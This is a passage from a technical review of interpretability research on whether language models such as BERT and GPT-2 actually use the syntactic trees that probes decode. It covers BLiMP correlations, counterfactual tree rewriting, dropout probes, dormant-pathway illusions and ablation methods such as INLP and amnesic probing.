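A model whose UUAS is 10 percentage points higher would be expected to score only 1.3 points higher on BLiMP, and this slope is not statistically significant. The structural probe explains about 5% of the variation between models. In the table, only the control probe has a significant result, and it also explains more of the variation than any syntax probe.

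The researchers then divided BLiMP into 13 phenomena and repeated the analysis for each, correcting for the number of tests. Only anaphor agreement ("Many girls insulted themselves" against "Many girls insulted herself") gave a significant result. The slope was 0.165 (p = 0.019) for the structural probe and 0.173 (p = 0.002) for the orthogonal probe, while the head-word probe showed no significant relationship. For subject–verb agreement, where one might expect trees to matter most, all three slopes were negative but not significant.

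The researchers distrust the anaphor result because the control probe produced an equally striking one. Its scores predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms, such as "broke" against "broken", with p = 0.009, although its training task was unrelated. If a probe can predict accuracy on one of 13 phenomena without being related to it, so can a syntax probe. This is an argument by analogy, since adding the control probe to the anaphor regression left the slope almost unchanged, at 0.168. However, the anaphor example can also be solved without a tree, because it contains only one noun that the pronoun could refer to.

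### Checking individual sentences

Overall UUAS counts every edge, including many that are irrelevant to the choice between the two sentences. The researchers therefore also examined a single *critical edge* per sentence in four difficult sets of pairs. In the example above, this is the edge between "prints" and "aggravate". Two sets tested agreement across an attractor, and two tested questions such as "Brett knew what many waiters find", where the critical edge links "what" to "find". In three of the four sets, for most models, the probe and the model succeeded or failed together on only 40% to 60% of pairs.

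A relationship can be strong even when the match rate suggests there is none. Suppose the results for 100 pairs were as follows.

| | Model chooses correctly | Model chooses wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds the edge | 40 | 0 |
| Probe misses the edge | 50 | 10 |

The match rate is 50%, because the probe and the model both succeed on 40 pairs and both fail on 10. Yet all the model's errors occur when the probe misses the edge, which is what we would expect if the model used the edge and the probe often failed to detect it. Match rates can also be misleadingly high. If a probe and a model each succeed on 90% of pairs for unrelated reasons, their results will still match on 82% of them. Comparing the model's accuracy with and without the edge would be more informative.

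Structural probes could plausibly make errors here, because BLiMP's attractor pairs have a noun between the subject and verb, and that pattern caused errors in the artificial sentences.

The model's choice is an imperfect measure too. Warstadt and colleagues found that models usually chose correctly when the ungrammatical sentence was a question without a necessary gap, but failed when it contained a gap it should not have. For example, "Brett knew that many waiters find" is ungrammatical because "find" lacks an object. A model might correctly link "what" to "find" in "Brett knew what many waiters find" and still give the ungrammatical version a higher probability, because "that" is much more likely than "what" after "knew".

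In a final test, the researchers compared UUAS on the pairs each model got right with UUAS on those it got wrong. Only eight of the 67 sets had at least five models whose trees were significantly better for the pairs they got right. Each model is compared only with itself, so differences between models cannot explain the result. But the sentences in a set share a template, which largely fixes the length and depth of each edge, the two properties that most affected probe accuracy in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*. Much of the remaining variation in UUAS may therefore come from edges that do not affect which sentence in a pair the model prefers.

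### How much does a missing correlation show?

The researchers conclude that probing does not reliably reveal a model's syntactic knowledge and that behavioural tests remain the best measure of it. Their results are strong evidence against using a probe score to predict which of two models will be more grammatical, but much weaker evidence that models do not use their trees.

Models can all use their trees even if UUAS does not correlate with accuracy on agreement. Suppose every model correctly encodes the edge between subject and verb and uses it to choose the verb's form, and the models differ only in how accurately they attach prepositions and adverbs. Their UUAS will vary while their accuracy on agreement stays the same. A positive correlation would also be ambiguous, because training on more text could improve trees and grammar independently.

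The sample is also small for detecting a modest relationship. The reported slope and p-value correspond to a correlation of about 0.28, and with 32 models a correlation must reach about 0.35 to be significant. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from just below zero to about 0.30. At the upper end, 10 more points of UUAS would go with 3 more points on BLiMP. These calculations treat the models as independent, although they include four versions of GPT-2 and five of Llama, and versions within each family share much of their design and training.

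A correlation is even harder to find when scores barely differ. Warstadt and colleagues tested the same four versions of GPT-2 and found nearly identical overall accuracy, although the largest has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Graichen and colleagues collected BLiMP results from 25 papers and found large differences between models within each phenomenon. Models that did well on one phenomenon also tended to do well on others, so BLiMP does measure stable differences in ability.

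Comparing models only at their best layers may hide relevant differences between their trees. T5 with 3 billion parameters exceeded 70% UUAS at its best layer but scored low at most others, yet the comparison treats it like a model whose tree is decodable throughout. In most of the models, the best layer was in the first half of the network, and a high score there does not show that the tree is still decodable in the layers that determine the output.

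### A structure that matters without a correlation

In at least one case, researchers found no correlation between a syntactic structure and grammatical accuracy, then found that suppressing the structure reduced that accuracy. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied attention in BERT. Each layer has several attention heads, which control how much information each word receives from the others. Some heads specialise in a grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its object. Choosing the best head for each relation gives a rough parse of the sentence.

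The accuracy of this parse did not correlate with BLiMP accuracy across 25 BERT models that differed only in the random choices made during training. Chen and colleagues then trained new models with an added penalty or reward for attention between grammatically linked words. The table shows averages over three training runs after 100,000 steps.

| Training | Prediction error | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
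| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Syntactic attention rewarded | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Syntactic attention penalised | 2.02 | 0.67 |

Penalising syntactic attention lowered BLiMP accuracy by 7 points. General damage to the model does not easily explain the drop, because rewarding syntactic attention increased prediction error more than penalising it did, yet left BLiMP accuracy unchanged. The timing also fits a causal role for syntactic attention. In ordinary training, it appeared abruptly and grammatical accuracy jumped soon afterwards, whereas the penalised models showed neither change.

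Chen and colleagues suggest that syntactic attention only has to reach a certain threshold. If all 25 original models were above it, further differences in parse accuracy would not affect grammatical behavior, which would explain the missing correlation. The same could be true of trees in activations, though this experiment did not examine them. The penalty also restricted how any kind of information could pass between linked words. Because it acted throughout training, the result concerns what a model needs in order to learn grammar, which may differ from what the finished model uses.

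### Measures that follow behaviour more closely

A different measure of tree structure did predict behaviour. *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (2022) estimates how closely a tree-structured computation can approximate what a transformer does. The researchers trained transformers on three tasks that convert one sequence into another. Among models with similar accuracy on familiar kinds of input, the more tree-like ones did better on new combinations of familiar parts. The models were trained for specific tasks, so the result may not extend to general language models, but it suggests that the choice of measure matters.

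Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, probed for grammaticality rather than trees. They averaged a model's activations over grammatical sentences and over ungrammatical ones, and used the difference between the averages as a probe. The probe has no other trained parameters. They fitted it to example sentences from linguistics articles and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP in 25 next-word models.

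The smallest model, with 14 million parameters, passed Li and Kim's threshold for successful decoding on 13% of the BLiMP sets, and the largest, with 14 billion, passed it on 94%. When they fitted the probe to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, its average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model, so the probe was not simply detecting probable sentences.

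They also used the probe to choose between the sentences in each pair and compared its choices with those based on the model's probabilities. The probe did up to 13.4 points worse than the probabilities in small models and up to 6.9 points better in large ones. On some sets of pairs the probe did better in nearly every model, while on others the probabilities did better. So even a probe trained to detect grammaticality directly does not just reproduce the model's behaviour. The probe does better in larger models, but size affects so many abilities that this trend does not show that the models use the direction the probe found.

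### Encoding what a task does not need

Conversely, a network can encode a property that does not help with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks choose an answer. For comparison, they trained other networks on an equally large sample of sentences with mixed tenses. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in new sentences, and did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and the object.

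The table gives probe accuracy (%) for one of their designs, a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varies | Pretrained word vectors, property fixed | Random word vectors, property varies | Random word vectors, property fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
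| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Whether the property could help with the task had almost no effect on probe accuracy, while the starting word vectors had a much larger one. Vectors trained earlier on other text already distinguish words like "walks" and "walked", and training on the new task didn't penalize the network for keeping that distinction. But the probes did better than chance even when the vectors started out random.

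To rule out hidden uses for a property, Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network classified whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, always after the first position, so it could not affect the answer. A probe still detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance. Networks with fewer units retained less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that networks keep it partly because they have spare capacity.

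Knowing a sentence's structure can, however, help a language model predict words. These experiments therefore suggest only that a high probe score cannot show that the model uses its trees, not that the trees are useless. Ravichander and colleagues point out that failing to decode a property can be more informative, since a network is unlikely to rely on information it does not contain.

### Publication bias and the wider literature

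In a systematic review by Graichen and colleagues, 85% of the 147 studies that used probes reported recovering syntactic information, and the rest had mixed or negative results. Probes succeeded at a similar rate for every kind of grammatical phenomenon, but the models' behaviour was less uniform. On BLiMP, the median model scored above 85% on each type of agreement but below 75% on several phenomena that also involve meaning, such as the use of "any" and "ever". Graichen and colleagues take this mismatch as further evidence that successful probing is not a reliable measure of how well a model represents syntactic information or whether it uses that information.

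The comparison is rough, however, because the review recorded each study's outcome as originally reported. A probe that barely beats its baseline may count as a success alongside a near-perfect one, so the review could list two phenomena as successes even if a model encodes them with very different accuracy.

Publication bias could produce the same uniform pattern. Researchers may be less likely to write up a null probing result, and journals may be less likely to accept it. Suppose half of all attempts to decode syntax succeed, and all of the successes but only one in six of the failures are published. About 86% of published attempts would then be successes. If failures were equally hard to publish for every phenomenon, published success rates would be high for all of them, even if the true rates differed. Nobody knows how many failures are missing. The review included preprints, which helps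 with studies that journals rejected but not with those that nobody wrote up.

This bias makes the 85% figure a poor estimate of how often probing works, but it probably did not create the basic finding that trees are decodable, which several groups have reproduced with different models and languages. Correcting for the bias would not show whether models use what the probes find, because 81% of the work in the review was purely observational.

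## Does rewriting the decoded tree change the model's output?

A more direct test than comparing scores is to change the tree inside a single model and see whether its predictions change to match. *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) does this with an ordinary syntactic probe. The method alters a sentence's activations until the probe decodes a different tree, then runs the rest of the network on these *counterfactual activations*.

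### One sentence, two trees

The method needs sentences with two valid parses, because if the new tree were wrong for the sentence, nobody could say what the model should predict. One test sentence, with a blank for the word that BERT has to fill in, is "The woman saw the boy and the dog ____ falling."

If the missing word is "was", the sentence has two clauses, "the woman saw the boy" and "the dog was falling". If it is "were", the woman saw that the boy and the dog were both falling. The table gives the tree distances that differ most clearly between the two readings, assuming that "falling" heads its clause and that the first of two coordinated items heads the second.

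| Pair of words | Singular parse ("was") | Plural parse ("were") |
|---|---|---|
| saw – boy | 1 | 2 |
| boy – dog | 3 | 1 |
| boy – falling | 2 | 1 |
| dog – falling | 1 | 2 |

To test the plural parse, a researcher goes through these steps:

1. Run the sentence through the first few layers of BERT and keep the activations of all its words.
2. Let a trained distance probe predict the tree distances, and measure how far they are from those of the plural parse.
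3. Work out how a small change to each entry of the activations would affect this error, and nudge every entry in the direction that reduces it. The probe and the network stay fixed.
4. Repeat until the error has not improved for 5,000 steps.
5. Pass the altered activations through the remaining layers and read off the prediction for the blank.

This step uses gradient descent, as probe training does, but it adjusts the activations while the probe stays fixed. If BERT uses the tree, the plural parse should make "were" and "are" more likely, and the singular parse should make "was" and "is" more likely. Tucker and colleagues compared the probabilities of five candidate words, rescaled to add up to 1. Both parses go through the same procedure, so general damage to the activations should affect the probabilities similarly in both cases. A consistent difference between the two cases is harder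 to explain if BERT doesn't use the tree.

### What happened in BERT

The researchers built 243 sentences on this pattern and used separate probes for each layer of BERT-large. They tried a linear distance probe, two- and three-layer distance probes, and a linear depth probe.

The distance probes moved the predictions in the right direction, and the three-layer probe worked better than the linear one. With the three-layer probe, the plural parse significantly raised the probability of plural words at layers 6 to 14, among others. It also raised it more than the singular parse did at layers 4 to 21. The depth probe produced no consistent change. (The advantage of the larger probes also bears on the dispute over simple and complex probes, since a probe that merely did its own parsing would have no obvious way to steer BERT.)

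The rewriting might have changed the verb form by altering only an encoding of whether the subject is singular or plural, which researchers can also edit on its own, rather than the tree. The second set of sentences makes this less likely because the choice of word there does not depend on number. In "When the dog scratched the vet ____ ran", an adverb such as "immediately" makes the vet the one who ran, while a noun or pronoun such as "she" makes the vet the one whom the dog scratched. Here too, rewriting with the three-layer distance probe shifted BERT towards adverbs when the chosen parse called for one, and the results for the two parses differed significantly at layers 5 to 19.

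Tucker and colleagues then ran the experiment on a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions about a text. The answers depended on the parse, as in "The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope?" If "with the telescope" belongs with "saw", the girl had it, and if it belongs with "the boy", he did. For each parse, they measured how likely the model was to start its answer in the first noun phrase.

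The probes recovered trees from this model about as well as from the original BERT, and they decoded the intended trees from the altered activations. But the model's answers hardly changed to match those trees. The choice of layer affected the answers more than the choice of parse, and no probe gave a consistent effect. The researchers suggested that the model might not have learned to use the syntax that the probes detected, though they noted that the result could not prove this.

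### The same tree stored twice

In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) pointed out that rewriting the decoded tree might not change a model's output even if the model uses the tree. This can happen because of *redundant encoding*, where the same information is stored in more than one part of the activations.

Their example is a model whose activation consists of two identical copies of a sentence's tree. The probe needs only one copy and may learn to ignore the other. If the later layers use the copy that the probe ignores, gradient descent will rewrite the copy they don't use.

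Suppose an activation has two entries, both 1 for the plural parse and both −1 for the singular parse. The probe reads only the second entry, and the later layers read only the first. Gradient descent towards the plural parse changes (−1, −1) to (−1, 1). The probe's output is now "plural", but the later layers still read −1, so the model predicts "was". A researcher would wrongly conclude that the model does not use the parse. If the probe had averaged the two entries, gradient descent would have changed both, giving (1, 1), and the model would have switched to "were".

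To check whether real activations overlap in this way, Tucker and colleagues split each fourth-layer activation from three BERT models in half. They then estimated how much information each half carries about a word's depth in the tree. If the halves held separate information, the two amounts would add up to the amount in the whole activation. The table gives the estimates in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

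| Model | First half | Second half | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Question answering | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Inference | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

In the original BERT, the two halves measured separately carry a total of 4.8 nats of information about depth, but the whole carries only 2.7, so most of that information is in both halves. This overlap may not show much about how BERT stores trees. Each half may preserve the words well enough for a parser to work from, in which case even an untrained network might show the same pattern. The estimates also don't show which parts the later layers use. Better evidence comes from making a probe account for the redundancy.

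### Dropout probes

A *dropout probe* is trained with dropout on its input, which sets a different random selection of the activation's entries to zero for each batch of examples. In the two-entry example, a probe that reads only the second entry fails whenever that entry is set to zero, so it learns to use both. The researcher switches dropout off before rewriting the activations, and gradient descent then changes every part the probe has learned to read.

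Tucker and colleagues compared three-layer probes with and without dropout on models derived from BERT-base. In the original BERT, dropout increased the effect of distance probes on the model's output. It also gave depth probes a clear effect, whereas those without dropout had little or none. The earlier failure of depth probes therefore does not show that BERT makes no use of depth.

The more important reversal was in the question-answering model. The new tests included questions such as "The stranger saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" With dropout probes, a parse in which both groups were tall made the model more likely to answer "the men and the women", and the other parse made it less likely. In one comparison at the second layer, switching the parse changed the probabilities by at most 2% with an ordinary probe and by roughly 20% with a dropout rate of 0.5. The effects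 were smaller for ambiguous relative clauses and for sentences like the one about the telescope, but dropout probes produced larger effects than ordinary ones on all three sets.

Redundancy was only part of the reason for the earlier null result. Even without dropout, the distance probe had a small effect on one set of questions when trained for up to 100 passes over the data, and a smaller effect when trained for 30, as in 2021. Better parsing can't explain the benefit of dropout, because dropout made the probes slightly worse at recovering trees even as it made them more useful for finding out what the model uses.

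Tucker and colleagues also tried to improve the model's answers by giving it the correct parse. They wrote 288 prompts such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?", where the singular verb shows that the cabinet is green. Then they rewrote the fourth layer's activations to match the correct tree. Accuracy rose with most settings, usually more with dropout probes.

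Dropout probes did only modestly better than ordinary probes on the small set of questions the researchers used to choose a layer. The best ordinary probe gave exactly the right answer 62.5% of the time at layer 4, and the best dropout probes 65.6%. The scores mostly move in steps of about 1.6 points, as they would with 64 questions, so the gap is about two questions. The experiment shows that a correct tree can push the model towards the correct answer. But the researchers supplied that tree, so the gain is weaker evidence of how often the model relies on a tree of its own.

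### Models that still did not respond

Two other models showed no effect with any probe. Both were trained on *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. One was trained on general examples, and the other was also trained on HANS, a set designed to defeat shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence follows from any sentence that contains all its words.

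In one test, both models judged whether "The person saw the keys in the cabinets which are green" implies that the keys are green. The answer depends on whether "which are green" describes the keys or the cabinets. Both models always answered yes, and rewriting the tree never changed their probabilities by more than 1%.

The researchers then supplied correct parses for unambiguous sentence pairs such as "The doctor near the actor danced. The actor danced". The first model always answered that the second sentence follows, so it scored 50%, and the correct parses did not help. The second model already scored 99% without them, which left almost no room for improvement, so its unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that it ignores syntax.

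The ambiguous sentences are more informative, but when a model is nearly certain of its answer, rewriting the tree can push it substantially towards another answer without visibly changing the probabilities. Measuring the scores before the softmax would show whether this happened. A dropout probe also corrects for only one way of missing a tree, and these models might store syntax in a form that none of the probes captured. The general training examples reward shortcuts, so it would not be surprising if the first model had stopped using its trees, but the experiment cannot establish that.

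### Trees built word by word

Next-word models have a harder task than BERT because they process each word using only that word and the ones before it. In "Even though the band left the party", "the party" could be the object of "left" or the subject of a new clause, as in "the party went on". In a model such as GPT-2, later words cannot change the activation at "party".

Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, first applied the structural probe to GPT-2. Before the verb "went" appeared, the probe attached "party" to "left". When "went" appeared, its activation was closer to that of "party" than the activation of "left" was, so the spanning tree now connected "party" to "went". The model could revise its apparent analysis without changing any earlier activation. But a spanning tree always connects every word, so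 it cannot show that a word does not yet have a head, or how likely each of two parses is.

The researchers therefore probed for *incremental parse states*, the partial trees that a parser has built at a given word. Their parser keeps unfinished pieces on a stack and has three actions: take the next word, attach the top piece to the one below it, or attach the lower piece to the top one. To parse "the dog barks", it takes "the" and "dog", attaches "the" to "dog", takes "barks" and attaches "dog" to it. The researchers compared three probes, each based on a different hypothesis about how GPT-2 might encode these actions.

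| Probe | What it uses | How it chooses an action |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Top two words on the stack | Connects them if their predicted tree distance is small, and makes the shallower word the head |
| Stack-based | Top two words on the stack | Applies a small non-linear network to their activations |
| No stack | All earlier words and the previous actions | Learns which earlier words to consult |

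The stack-based probe built more accurate trees than either alternative. The probe without a stack was better at predicting individual actions but worse at assembling them into a tree.

Eisape and colleagues then used each probe to rewrite GPT-2's activations before the disputed continuation. If the new parse made "the party" the start of a clause, "went on" should become more likely. In both the smallest and the largest version of GPT-2, only the stack-based probe reliably had the expected effects. The largest effect was at layer 2 of the small model, where continuations of this kind became about eight times as likely on average. The paper gives this as 3 nats, but a factor of eight is 3 bits, or about 2.1 nats. The effects were significant at several layers, but the researchers describe them as small in absolute terms. Results for continuations that fit both parses, or neither, were harder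 to interpret.

They conclude that GPT-2 learns stack-like representations of syntax. The comparison favours that hypothesis over the two alternatives, but the parsing procedure outside GPT-2 maintains the stack and selects which two words the probe sees. The experiment therefore supports the view that activations contain usable information about whether two words should be connected, but does not show that GPT-2 itself keeps track of a stack. The stack-based probe is also more flexible than the geometric one, which may explain part of its success.

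### Activations that the model would never produce

All these positive results depend on activations produced by gradient descent rather than by running the model on a sentence. Gradient descent stops when the probe decodes the intended tree, and the procedure does not require the result to resemble an activation that occurs when the model reads text.

Even a mild edit can move activations outside their normal range. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in which all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. They also found unnatural activations with three common methods of altering a network,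 though they did not test rewriting syntactic trees.

They regard only some of these departures as a problem. If the later layers don't use the unnatural part, it doesn't affect the output. The departure is harmful when the unnatural part produces the expected answer by a route the model does not normally use, because the experiment then seems to confirm a mechanism that isn't there.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a network in which exactly this happens. It has one input x, three hidden units and one output:

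hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit

The third unit alone produces the output, which always equals the input. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, which makes it a *dormant pathway*.

Suppose someone trains a probe to read x from the hidden units, and the probe learns to add the first two. It is perfectly accurate, because the second is always 0. For x = 1, the units are (1, 0, 1). To make the probe read 5, gradient descent raises the first two units equally, giving (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The edit works because it switches on the second unit, which is normally silent. On unedited inputs, the probe's reading comes entirely from the first unit, which the network ignores, so the edit does not show that the network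 uses what the probe reads.

Makelov and colleagues studied *activation patching* rather than using probes in this way. Activation patching copies part of an activation from one run of a network into another, and they used an optimisation method to choose a single direction to copy. They looked for the information that leads GPT-2 to choose "Mary" as the next word when the text says that Mary and John went to the store and then ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The table shows how much copying reduced the model's preference for the correct name. Above 100%, the preference reversed on average. One column covers the hidden units inside a component of layer 8, and the other covers the word's full activation after that layer.

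| What the researchers copied | Hidden units in one component | Full activation after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without the part that the next weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Intervening on one direction in the component had a large effect, even though copying all the hidden units slightly strengthened the correct answer. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself eliminated most of the effect. Makelov and colleagues infer that intervening on the direction activated a dormant pathway. They found an even more effective direction after replacing the component's weights with random numbers. In the full activation, however, the three interventions had similar effects, and Makelov and colleagues consider the direction found there genuine.

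### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard the phenomenon as a fact about how information spreads across a network's units, and they show that a direction everyone accepts can fail the test.

In the three-unit network, the third unit clearly carries the input. But the output depends on the second and third units in the proportion 2 to 1, so the third unit's direction doesn't match the direction the output depends on. Part of the third unit's direction therefore counts as disconnected. Removing that part leaves only 20% of the effect, so copying from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. This test would therefore classify the network's actual mechanism as an illusion.

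Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The direction with the 46.7% effect changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. A measure based on relative preference can exaggerate an effect, since a fall in a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50% in that preference but does not change the answer. In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction probably would not work for other facts.

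Makelov and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They noted that the roles of the units in the small network are partly arbitrary, because rotating the hidden units exchanges those roles. They also argued that a 46.7% shift matters in a model where several components contribute to one answer, since three such shifts would change the prediction. But the reply shows that removing the disconnected part is not a sufficient test. It doesn't explain why one direction should have a much larger effect than all the hidden units together.

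*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen. For small changes, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of copying all of it, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In the paper's simplest case, the input changes an activation by (1, 0), and the output rises equally with both entries. Copying the whole activation has an effect of 1, but copying along the single direction with the largest effect gives 1.207, because this also changes the second entry, which the input doesn't change.

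Methods that search for the largest effect tend to find such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz set the search to match the effect of copying everything instead, most of the excess disappeared. A larger effect alone is therefore not better evidence that a direction carries the information in question.

### How far the objection reaches

The tree experiments are less exposed to this problem, partly because their gradient descent optimizes for the probe and never uses the model's prediction. It therefore does not search for a direction that changes "was" to "were". A dormant pathway could produce the observed results only if the probe's directions happened to activate it in the right way for each parse. The experiments also altered full activations, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer false successes because no earlier component can bypass the edit.

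But the experiments lack a natural point of comparison. In activation patching, a researcher can copy the whole activation from a real run to see how large the effect should be. That isn't possible here, because the same ambiguous sentence never produces the rewritten activations. A researcher could compare them with activations from sentences that force one parse, although those sentences would contain different words.

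Measuring how far an edited activation lies from natural ones is not enough to show that the edit worked through the right mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models, including GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test sentence, so the researchers could switch them off and see which successful edits had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of distance from natural activations were worse than chance at identifying those edits, which tended to be closer to natural activations than the others.

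Liu and Chen had more success with a test on later layers. They forced each unit there to stay within the range it shows in ordinary runs that lead to the same answer, then measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. The test detected planted pathways well when the pathways drove individual units outside their usual range, but much less reliably when only the combination of unit values was unusual.

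In GPT-2 and Pythia without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on units outside their normal range. In the Qwen model, the share reached about 30% for subject–verb agreement, but only when the researchers barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These figures suggest that false successes of the detectable kind are rare in older next-word models under ordinary conditions. They do not cover BERT or edits made with syntactic probes, but the same check would work there. If the model still favours "were" after an edit to the plural parse, with every later unit staying within its normal range, a dormant pathway becomes a much less plausible explanation.

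## Does deleting the decoded structure show that the model needs it?

Deleting a tree, unlike rewriting it, doesn't require a sentence with a second valid parse. In an *ablation*, a researcher removes the part of the activations that a probe reads, runs the rest of the network, and checks whether its accuracy falls. If the network needs the structure, it should do worse without it. This prediction is vaguer than the one for rewriting, which should turn "was" into "were", because many kinds of damage make a network's answers worse.

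### Deleting one direction

The simplest ablation removes a single direction. If h is an activation and ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the ablated activation is

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

The dot product h · ŵ measures how far h extends along ŵ, and the subtraction removes that much. For h = (2, 1) and ŵ = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2, so h′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of h′ and ŵ is 0. After the ablation, every activation has a dot product of 0 with ŵ, so the probe can no longer tell activations apart.

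A different probe might still be able to decode the structure after the deletion. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang tested this with a *refit check*, which trains a new probe on the ablated activations. The four-layer networks came in five designs, including transformers and Mamba, which updates a running state instead of using attention. Each network learned one of three tasks: report whether a string of 0s and 1s has contained an odd number of 1s so far (*parity*), track the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of three objects, or report how deeply the current position is nested in a string of brackets.

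After the ablation, new probes recovered the same information as the original ones. On brackets, accuracy at the transformer's first layer stayed at 1.000. On parity, accuracy at Mamba's last layer went from 0.987 to 0.988. Across 60 trained networks, 58 of the new probes came within 0.02 of the original score. A probe with more than two labels uses several directions, and deleting all of them at once did not prevent recovery either.

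The effect on the networks' own accuracy was less uniform. Deleting the probe's direction reduced it by close to a third on brackets but by at most 4.9% on the other two tasks. (An appendix lists parity drops of 19% and 32% for two of the designs, which exceed that maximum.) The usual interpretation would be that the networks need the bracket depth and hardly need the parity.

That interpretation fails if the encoding is redundant, as it could be in the tree-rewriting experiments. In Jiang's example, a network stores a label y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first entry. The ablation leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y perfectly. The network's accuracy collapses if the later layers read the first entry and stays the same if they read the second, but the ablation doesn't delete y in either case.

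Jiang concludes that neither a large drop nor a small one shows whether a network needs the property. This is plainly right for small drops. A large drop is slightly stronger evidence, because in the example it occurs only if the later layers rely on the deleted entry. But a direction in a real network may carry information besides y, so a large drop shows that the network relies on something in that direction, but not whether that something is y.

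Small drops can also come from the choice of direction or layer. Researchers often rescale activations before training a probe so that all entries vary equally. Converting the probe's direction back to the original scale then gives large weights to entries that barely vary. In a pretrained Mamba model with 130 million parameters, the resulting parity direction carried no more variance than a random one, so the 0.02% drop from deleting it doesn't show whether the model needs parity. On brackets, probes were perfect at several consecutive layers, which makes the choice of "best" layer arbitrary. For the four-layer Mamba, the third layer was chosen in some training runs, where the ablation caused a drop of 12% to 14%, and the fourth in others, where it caused no drop.

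### Deleting every direction a linear probe can find

The obvious remedy is to keep deleting until new probes fail. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method for this, *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), mainly to remove gender from word vectors.

If W is a linear probe's matrix of weights, with one row per label, its scores for an activation h are Wh. The activations for which Wh = 0 form the *nullspace* of W, where the probe has nothing to go on. INLP moves each activation to the nearest point in the nullspace. If the rows of a matrix R are perpendicular, have length 1 and cover the same directions as the rows of W, the matrix that does this is

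P = I − RᵀR

where I leaves an activation unchanged. With a single row, this is the formula for deleting one direction. The method then trains a second probe on the projected activations, deletes its directions too, and continues until no new probe does better than always guessing the most common label. The whole deletion is the product

P = Pₘ … P₂P₁

In the example with h = (y, y), the first round leaves (0, y) and the second leaves (0, 0). Every round begins with the refit check.

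### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They erased each property from the last layer's activations, passed the result to BERT's output step and measured how often BERT still produced the right word. Removing any large part of an activation does damage, so they compared each erasure with deleting the same number of random directions. The table gives percentages. BERT scored 94% without any deletion, which is high because the word it had to predict was visible in the input.

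| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before | Words right after erasure | Words right after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to head (41 types) | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Basic part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Word starts a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
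| Word ends a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that is decodable but not needed at this point in the network. The probes clearly beat the score of about 59% from always guessing the most common label, yet BERT predicts words slightly better after the boundaries are erased. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries earlier. When they hid the word to be predicted, erasing the boundaries from the middle layers hurt prediction most, though the loss was small.

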